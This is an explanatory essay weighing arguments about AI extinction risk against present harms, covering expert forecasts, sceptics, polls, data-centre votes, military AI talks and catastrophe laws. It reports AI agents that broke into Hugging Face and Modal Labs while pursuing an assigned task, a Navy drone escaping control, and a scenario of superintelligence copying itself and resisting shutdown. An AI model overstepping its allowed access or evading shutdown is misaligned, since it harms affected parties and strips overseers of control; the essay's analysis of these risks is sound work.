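Such large disagreements can come from much smaller ones. Suppose two people accept that extinction requires all five steps of the argument about loss of control. One gives each step a 40 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and the other gives each 80 per cent. Multiplying the five chances gives about 1 per cent for the first person and 33 per cent for the second. Each may find the other's estimate unreasonable, though neither thinks any step is certain or impossible.

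### Who counts as an expert?

In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball is dismayed that journalists trusted Coxon and Hubinger because they build the technology. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that people in the industry get wide-eyed attention while critics end up in a "sceptics box". Building a language model doesn't make someone an expert on economies, armies or human minds, all of which matter to whether AI could take over. AI executives also profit when investors believe their product is nearly omnipotent. In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

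Self-interest cannot explain all of the evidence, though. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a journal to take its survey, and most of them don't work for the companies in the race. The survey probably underrepresents those companies, because they now publish less. But only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

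Ball also objects that AGI is badly defined. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews, 22 per cent said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had predicted it would arrive around 2050. Both groups could be right, because Cybernews defined AGI only as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ball thinks companies choose abilities that AI might achieve and customers will pay for, then call the collection general intelligence.

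Kaplan goes further and compares intelligence to beauty, which nobody can measure on a single scale. This is a good reason to distrust a chart that shows AI "overtaking" humans on a particular date. But a machine that was better than its opponents at hacking, planning and persuasion could do great damage even if it were worse than them at other things.

### Reasons to expect less

Other sceptics accept that AI is improving but doubt that this will lead to superintelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models fail on problems unlike those in their training data, and that making them larger won't fix this. In the Cybernews poll, 52 per cent of researchers thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19 per cent were sure that current methods were enough. But a breakthrough can come quickly, and some of Marcus's examples of what language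 models couldn't do are already out of date. He still signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, because he also worries about unreliable AI.

Kaplan expects AI's self-improvement to level off. A programmer might cut a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one, then to a tenth of a second, but no browser can show a page before someone asks for it. The example supports him only in part, because the browser became a hundred times faster before reaching its limit, and nobody knows whether AI will reach its limits before or after it far exceeds people.

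Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners bought electric motors long before they learned to rearrange their factories around them. A hospital cannot hand its patients to a new model as soon as the model does well on a test, because doctors, insurers and regulators have to adapt. On this view, intelligence alone doesn't give a machine power, because people would still have to connect it to things, and they would have time to notice problems.

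This seems right about hospitals but is less reassuring about armies, since Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days. A company may also use a powerful model internally for AI research long before anyone outside adopts it, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent an accident at the company.

Heidy Khlaaf's objection to judging military AI by general test scores applies to forecasts too. If a high score is poor evidence that a model is safe for targeting, a rising score is also poor evidence of how a future model would take over a power station. She doesn't conclude from this that AI is safe.

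An AI could cause a disaster without desiring freedom, by pursuing an assigned goal in a way its users never intended. Sceptics most often object that computers do not want anything. Kaplan says the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not seek freedom, since they finished the assigned task and reported their results. But the break-in is a small example of an AI pursuing its goal in an unintended way. Kaplan would call it a bug, and if such a bug occurred in a much more capable system, the important question would be whether anyone could still fix it.

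### Would people have time to step in?

Even if all this is possible, people might stop it. In 2023, four researchers called AI's existential risk an illusion and pointed out that AI depends on people for electricity and chips. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building a doomsday computer in the first place.

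Swoboda and colleagues think these chances would be of little use once a superintelligence existed. It could copy itself to other computers, earn money on financial markets, or embed itself in a power grid so that shutting it down would cause chaos. It would also expect people to try to shut it down. This reply depends on what superintelligence is assumed to be. If it means a machine that can outwit everyone at everything, it follows that people couldn't switch it off. A sceptic can answer that real machines, even very capable ones, may need rare parts, make mistakes, and face other AI systems that work for people.

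Pinker's advice is better because it applies while people are still in charge. But to follow it, they would have to recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and persuade every competitor not to build one either. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. (One of the paper's seven authors works at the institute.) Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone training its next model is modest evidence that companies can stop, but no other company was involved and the delay could be as short as six weeks.

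Another argument is that AI is dangerous only because of human frailties such as carelessness, malice and bad governance, so better training, testing and regulation would prevent extinction as well as lesser harms. This is partly true and appeals to people who want to deal with present harms first. But if every disaster counts as human frailty because a person built the machine, the argument no longer rules anything out. Some frailties may also be impossible to cure. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that working out which ones matter most may require studying how AI could cause extinction.

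The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation* that people might lose control without any uprising. He expects them to delegate too much authority to machines, and he treats this as an existential threat. In the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale AI risks, says people already delegate decisions about whom to kill in war.

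Delegation helps explain why people might not notice a problem in time. A manager who checks every decision an assistant makes gains little from having an assistant, so people will check AI less as it gets better. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds can still refuse. If a whole government worked that way, its officials might keep their formal power to refuse long after they had lost the knowledge they needed to use it. This falls well short of showing that AI would cause extinction, because officials who depend on a machine can make terrible mistakes without it being a machine that has the goal of getting rid of them.

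### Why not wait for proof?

Most safety rules come from failures. When an airliner crashes, the deaths are permanent, but investigators can find the cause and engineers can fix other aircraft. After the strike on Minab, the US military could correct its database and change how officers check it. Nobody could do the same after extinction, and if people permanently lost control of AI, they could understand their mistake but not correct it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

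The main thing that forecasts add to the argument from present harms is a reason to stop a company from training a model that it might never release. If a chatbot has injured people, a government can reasonably demand tests before the company releases the next one, but it would be much harder to use that injury as a reason to stop the training. Forecasts can provide a reason because a sufficiently capable model might escape or sabotage its makers' work while it was still inside the company.

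Because the predicted harm is irreversible, pressing on when the danger is real is also a worse mistake than pausing when it is imaginary, which only delays the benefits by some years. But a pause merely postpones the risk unless people use the time to find out whether the danger is real or to reduce it.

Sceptics can reply that smaller failures will come first. The break-in at Hugging Face led both companies to patch the flaws the agents had used. Learning from failure may be enough if AI gets more dangerous in small steps. But if it improves in large jumps, or behaves well until it can no longer be corrected, people may learn the wrong lessons from the small failures. The evidence so far doesn't settle which is more likely.

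Like those who warn of extinction, defenders of the AI race predict an irreversible disaster, in their case permanent domination by China. Neither side can dismiss the other's prediction as speculative while treating its own as fact.

### Can you multiply a guess by 8 billion?

If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, about as many as in the Second World War. Nobody has attributed anything close to that many deaths to AI now in use. The calculation doesn't assume that people not yet born matter as much as people alive today, an idea O'Sullivan criticises, though the number would be far larger if they do.

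The 80 million is the average number of deaths expected from the whole risk, not the number of lives a particular policy would save. A treaty that cut the chance of extinction from 1 to 0.9 per cent would save 8 million lives on average. A treaty that let a more reckless country take the lead could lead to more deaths.

The sum also leaves out the people AI might save. Kaplan says road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and that self-driving vehicles could cut those deaths by 80 to 90 per cent. If a slowdown delayed this benefit worldwide by one year, at least 800,000 more people would die. Even with that delay, the slowdown would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. It might not delay self-driving cars at all, since they have little to do with chatbots.

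Nobody can measure a change that small, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that the estimates are too unreliable to guide policy at all. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no agreed theory from which to calculate its probability. By contrast, insurers can price fire risk because houses burn down every year, and engineers can calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts. Forecasters who predict elections well may not predict extinction well, and testing whether they do would be nearly impossible. If someone gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters and was exactly right, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that none of them happened.

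The numbers show how serious the objection is. LeCun's upper limit of 0.01 per cent gives 800,000 expected deaths, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent gives about 30 million, and a 10 per cent chance gives 800 million. Yampolskiy's estimate gives a number close to the entire world population.

One reply is that uncertainty about a probability doesn't make it zero. Someone who finds 0.01 per cent and 2 per cent equally believable can take the average, which is about 1 per cent. That is fair, but the average is still unstable. If the same person gives Yampolskiy even a 1 per cent chance of being right, it doubles. The most alarmed forecaster therefore largely determines the result unless his estimate is given no weight at all.

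How much this matters depends on the decision. Imagine that a rule on testing and securing models removes a hundredth of the extinction risk but causes 1,000 deaths by delaying new medicines. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the rule saves 800,000 lives on average. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, it saves 8,000, so it is still worth having. A long halt might remove half of the risk but cause 10 million deaths. It would save 40 million lives on average at 1 per cent, but only 400,000 at 0.01 per cent. People who disagree about the probability can therefore agree on the testing rule, but not on the halt.

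We can also judge the danger by each person's risk of death instead of total expected deaths. In its work on nuclear power stations, Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year. A 1 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over a century would expose everyone to that risk. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade averages more than 1 per cent a year, over 100 times the limit. By this standard, anyone who accepts his estimate should want his employer to stop, however many lives AI might save.

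Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chairs the International AI Safety Report, reaches a similar view from the precautionary principle. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating uncontrolled AGI. This puts the burden of proof on the builder. If a reactor's engineers had no idea how likely it was to explode, a regulator wouldn't treat their ignorance as a reason to license it.

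A sceptic can fairly object that nobody should have to disprove every imaginable disaster before building something, so critics of a project need to show that the danger is plausible. For future AI, the laboratory tests and the judgement of many researchers are enough to show this, and they justify requiring companies to show that a much more capable model is safe before they train it. This evidence doesn't show that extinction is likely, and regulators can't use it to determine how much capability is too much.

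## Which argument persuades the public, and which has changed policy?

Americans worry more about what AI does now than about extinction, and in November 2026 people angry about data centres won dozens of local votes. Fear of catastrophe has helped produce state laws on frontier models, a voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies, and talks with China. None of these measures stops an American company from training a more capable model.

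### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the distraction claim, that warnings of extinction make people worry less about present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

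Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants in the third experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The first two experiments each used some of these questions.

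The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could easily be chance.

One result did support the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold even if every effect were zero. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold. The larger third experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero, and its results are hard to reconcile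 with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points. A large distraction effect looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful than the title of her article, saying that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

The experiments also used only five headlines, which barely changed what people thought about extinction, so they are weak evidence about what years of coverage might do. Participants also didn't have to choose between the dangers when rating them, so someone could give both nine out of ten and still read about only one.

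Participants in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although extinction would be far worse than losing jobs. Some may have rated how seriously they took each subject instead of the impact it would have if it happened.

### Which message would make people act?

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least persuasive of four randomly chosen messages. On average, people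 saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives. Pollsters use this method, called MaxDiff, because it prevents people from rating everything as important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and was worst or second worst in most demographic groups. It did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

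Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down its score. Mental health also scored badly, mainly because people disliked one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Extinction might also have scored higher with better-written messages.

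MaxDiff also measures only relative strength. If 60 per cent of people would sign a petition about jobs, extinction would rank second whether 55 per cent or 5 per cent would sign one about it. The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

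The four researchers have a stake in the subject, because they recommend the kind of campaign that organisations like their employers might run. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. But they take extinction seriously and are not trying to discredit the people who warn about it. They hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to rules that also make a catastrophe less likely.

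They also looked at Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, but far more people searched for "AI suicide" after newspapers reported the death of Adam Raine. The data end a year before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and put extinction back in the news.

### Opinions about military AI

Three-quarters of Americans think AI is still too unreliable to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, according to Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. A campaigner writing for The Progressive credited this finding to Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, but Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* is a collection of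 other organisations' surveys that includes results from this poll.

In the same poll, 79 per cent said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. Democrats and Republicans agreed equally often. Only 21 per cent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 per cent preferred to research them without deploying them and 13 per cent opposed even the research. Yet 71 per cent agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend itself against enemies who might use them. Many Americans therefore want a person to control the weapons and their country to keep up with its rivals.

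Gallup found the same conflict in 2025. Asked about the United States developing autonomous weapons, 48 per cent of people were opposed and 39 per cent in favour, but support rose to 53 per cent when people were asked to imagine that other countries had developed them first. Public opinion here follows the logic of a security dilemma, so a government that wants to race can win support by persuading voters that its rival has already started.

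In March 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked 2,200 adults whether the military should adopt safeguards against two uses of AI, mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons that no person oversees. Two-thirds said it definitely or probably should. Because the question combined the two uses, the result doesn't show which one people had in mind. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress in which 53 per cent said the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations. Many of these opinions may be new and easy to change, since 56 per cent of respondents to a Morning Consult poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

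People outside the United States also distinguish between uses. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average score was still at least 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put Britain above it.) In every country, people were more willing to accept AI that identifies targets for air strikes, which the coalition of June 2026 wants to ban.

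Frightening people about AI may not turn them against its military uses. In the survey, each extra point of worry about AI's risks went with 0.10 points more support for military uses, and each extra point of belief in its benefits went with 0.45 points more. The questions about risk covered lost jobs and manipulated voters as well as loss of control and threats to humanity's existence, so the result doesn't favour either argument. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous may not want their own country to be without it, but they add that a survey taken at one time cannot confirm this.

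### Do people want AI to slow down?

Most Americans say they do, at least when a pollster asks. Public Citizen's collection includes these results:

| Poll | Position | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | Prefer a "careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and of Republicans |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, September 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
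| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks | 80% |
| Ipsos, March 2026 | The development of AI needs to slow down | 66% |

The polls' questions differ more than their percentages do. Public Citizen headed the Fox News poll "80% of Voters Say Go Slow", but a careful approach need not be slow. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, found 64 per cent support for a much stronger measure. The AI Policy Institute came closest to asking about the race with China, but it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. In the Ipsos poll, 76 per cent also felt that people need to keep up with AI as it advances.

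None of these results can show which argument persuaded anyone, because a parent worried about chatbots and a researcher worried about extinction would both tell Ipsos that AI should slow down. The polls also leave out most of the downsides of slowing down. The Gallup question mentions slower development, but a voter who accepts that in a survey may feel differently if the government says the country could lose a war as a result.

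### Distraction in newspapers, budgets and parliaments

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and calls the distraction claim simply untrue. The experiments do not settle the question, because they tested only whether the public becomes less worried about present harms. Newspapers, donors and legislators have limited space, money and time, so they could still neglect present harms in favor of extinction risk even if ordinary readers worry about both.

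*Nature* made the complaint about public debate in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called fearmongering about it unconstructive. To prove them right, a researcher would have to show that newspapers published fewer articles on, say, biased software when they published more on extinction. Warnings of extinction may also prompt coverage of present harms. In September 2026, Natasha Lennard responded to such warnings from executives by writing in The Intercept about the present harms they left out.

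In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This supports the distraction claim, since a public body with a limited budget chose severe risks over a present harm. But extinction was only part of the reason, because ministers also wanted the institute to work on crime and national security.

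The United States announced in November 2023 that ten charitable foundations would give more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including protecting workers and democracy. Britain opened a summit on the dangers of frontier models the same day. Attention to AI seems to have brought in money for both causes, but nobody knows what the foundations would have given otherwise.

In early 2024, a House of Lords committee said that fears about AI threatening human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article argues that both the existential and the immediate accounts of AI's danger neglect people in the global South.

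California has shown that a legislature can deal with both. Within about two weeks in autumn 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and the law that requires companion chatbots to respond properly to suicidal users. The state passed about 900 bills that year, so passing one AI law hardly limited its ability to pass the other. Congress passes far fewer, so the distraction claim is more plausible there. But its most notable recent AI law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, deals with a present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent, including fakes made with AI. Congress has passed nothing comparable on extinction. If anything has kept it from regulating present harms, lobbying by technology companies is a better explanation than distraction.

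### Data centres at the ballot box

Voters in ten states decided on local measures to restrict data centres on 3 November 2026, and the industry lost almost everywhere, though counts differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, counts one industry win, in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44 successful measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, also give 44, out of 47, though elsewhere they say that only one failed and eight were still undecided.

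Slade and colleagues, who work for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, calculated that 77 per cent of the 265,967 votes on these measures favoured restrictions. That is about 205,000 people, while a US midterm election usually draws more than 100 million. Data centres were probably already unpopular in the places that held a vote. But a survey in August, cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), found that 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities.

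Some measures only advised officials to act, while others were strict. Voters in one part of Kansas passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to decide on further measures in December.

The state elections may matter more. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had demanded a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026). James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wants to end a data-centre tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion.

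It is harder to say how many votes the issue changed. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had called for a national moratorium, 17 of whom took their seats from Republicans. They don't say how many candidates who called for one lost, so their count cannot show that the position helped. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. In an NBC exit poll reported in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But people tend to call an issue important when a pollster names it. In a Wisconsin poll before the election, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

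Present harms clearly persuaded these voters. A professor in Ohio found that voters in cities, suburbs and farming areas were worried about electricity bills and grid reliability. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. Few voters seem to have voted to prevent superintelligence or end competition with China.

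The votes could still slow the commercial race, because companies need data centres. Analysts mostly expected tighter rules, with some projects moving to other states, which would not take those companies out of the race. Texas is especially important because about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030 is expected to be there. A statewide moratorium would be much harder to avoid than a ban in one town. Even Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who lost to Hinojosa, had paused new data-centre connections to the grid during an energy audit.

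### Military contracts and the talks in Geneva

Campaigners against military AI have sometimes persuaded a company to drop a customer. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against its work on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting project. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, and Palantir took over much of the work. Google abandoned its promise in February 2025 and by May 2026 had agreed terms for the Pentagon's classified systems.

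In 2025 Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit after pressure from its own workers and from MPower Change, the group whose campaigner wrote for The Progressive. The Guardian's reporting also pushed Microsoft to act, so the campaigners share the credit with journalists. The same campaigner praises Apple for cancelling a contract tied to Maven but doesn't say what difference that made. In the two better-documented cases, present harms and fear of military AI changed what a supplier did but not the army's policy.

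Only governments can bind every supplier at once. Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. At the latest conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted countries to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

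About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. The conference had already cancelled some formal sessions because Russia objected to the procedure, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement. One diplomat from a country that wants new laws called it disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

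Under such a rule, the result mainly reflects what the most reluctant country will accept. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Most of the world's governments therefore seem persuaded, but several of those that are not make the weapons.

The talks are also not a clear test of present harms alone, because campaigners began pressing for a ban in 2013, when they were mostly warning about weapons that armies might build one day. Since then, autonomous weapons have appeared in Ukraine and elsewhere, and the Red Cross, the Pope and Guterres have all asked for binding rules. The main opponents have kept their position even as the evidence of harm has grown.

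Some observers and former military officers now want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did in 1997 and 2008. Those treaties were strong because countries that disagreed, including the United States, Russia and China, stayed away. A treaty on autonomous weapons might be strong for the same reason. It would stop many countries from joining the arms race, but not the countries leading it.

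### Laws and agreements about catastrophe

People who fear catastrophic AI have won binding laws in some states. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, a broader bill. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

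These laws are stricter than anything the Geneva talks have produced, but they regulate only paperwork and incidents. A company that publishes its plan and follows it can train as powerful a model as it likes. President Trump's administration has also been trying to overturn state AI laws in court.

Trump himself accepted a weaker agreement on 29 September 2026, when he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

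Four days earlier, the United States had announced its Super Intelligence Dialogue with China, which will not limit what either country builds. China's statement instead called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

In less than three weeks, Trump went from rejecting Dario Amodei's call for slower development to putting "superintelligence" in the titles of two agreements. The White House was now using the same word as people who had spent years warning about superintelligence. But they had wanted governments to slow or stop the race, and Trump agreed only to oversee it better.

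### Where both arguments helped

The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws shows why it can be impossible to tell how much each argument contributed to a policy outcome. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had objected that the ban would leave children and musicians unprotected. Groups worried about catastrophic AI also opposed it, as did state officials who wanted to keep their powers, and Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. Each could claim credit, but the majority was so large that the ban would probably have failed even if any one of them had not opposed it.

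The agreements of September 2026 came just after Coxon and Evan Hubinger warned that AI might kill everyone, but also after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The victims could see the break-ins as a present harm, and people who feared loss of control could see them as a small example of it. Officials may have had the warning and the break-ins in mind, along with the president's coming meetings with Xi Jinping, and the order of events alone doesn't show which mattered most.

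People debating data centres combine the two arguments less often, but some politicians use both. Senator Bernie Sanders, who called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, has warned about lost jobs and about people losing control of AI. If Congress passed his moratorium, campaigners against present harms and those worried about superintelligence would both have helped.

### Does fear start a race or stop it?

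The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that warnings about imminent superintelligence fed the race they were meant to prevent. Someone who hears that a machine will soon be able to do anything may conclude that nobody should build it. But an investor may conclude that it would be worth a lot of money, and a general may conclude that the enemy must not get it first.

Sam Altman has provided some of the best evidence that warnings about superintelligence can speed up the race to build it. In February 2023 he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but he was in a position to know why he had co-founded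 OpenAI. He had also used fear of China to ask American officials for money. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and then built one of its strongest competitors.

But the warnings cannot explain the whole race. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT each week, which would attract investors even if nobody had written about extinction. Armies also want AI for faster targeting in ordinary wars. Marcus's claim is more convincing about how the leading laboratories began than about why so much money followed.

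Kritski and Almeida draw the opposite lesson from nuclear and biological weapons, which they think governments restrained out of fear. The history of nuclear weapons supports both them and Marcus. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American project. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The next year they set up a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

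Warnings about superintelligence can give governments a reason to race or a reason to cooperate, depending on which fear they produce. Einstein feared that a particular enemy would get the bomb, which was a reason to build it first. After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments had reason to cooperate because they feared a war that neither could survive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that superintelligence will kill everyone no matter who builds it. A government that believed them would have no reason to race, but one that believes only that superintelligence will be enormously powerful will race harder. Trump's summary, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", suggests that he heard only the part about power. Gallup's respondents reacted in much the same way when they imagined that other countries had autonomous weapons first.

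Biological weapons are a weaker precedent. Fear and disgust helped produce the 1972 convention, but the United States had already decided it could do without biological weapons because it had nuclear ones. Few American officials think the country could do without AI.

The test ban was also partly a response to present harm. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout, and scientists in St Louis had been collecting children's milk teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. Parents could object to the fallout without predicting a nuclear war. The treaty dealt with their complaint by moving American and Soviet tests underground, and both countries used the underground tests to keep developing new weapons. Limits on the number of missiles came only with later agreements, which owed more to the fear of war.

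Even that fear drew on experience. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when millions of Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, they already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many older people had lived through the bombing of other cities. Nobody has comparable memories of a superintelligence, so people who warn governments about one have to rely on laboratory tests, forecasts and a few break-ins by software.

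## Where do the two concerns meet, and where do they conflict?

People who object to present harms and people who fear extinction often criticize the same conduct. Both groups complain that armies and companies use AI before they know how reliable it is, let it make decisions because people are too slow, and rarely answer for the results. They disagree more about remedies. Banning AI from choosing targets would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence, and a pause on training new models would leave existing weapons in service.

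### Shared causes

The same accident can worry both groups. Hehir writes that in a recent US Navy test, a drone escaped human control for only three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. People concerned with present harms see an unreliable machine that the Navy should not have been operating near people, and those who fear loss of control may add that a more capable machine could be much harder to bring back under control.

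Both armies and AI companies also hand authority to machines because they want speed. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target has left most of the judgement to software. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter similarly feared that once AI automated AI research, people might no longer understand the results they were approving.

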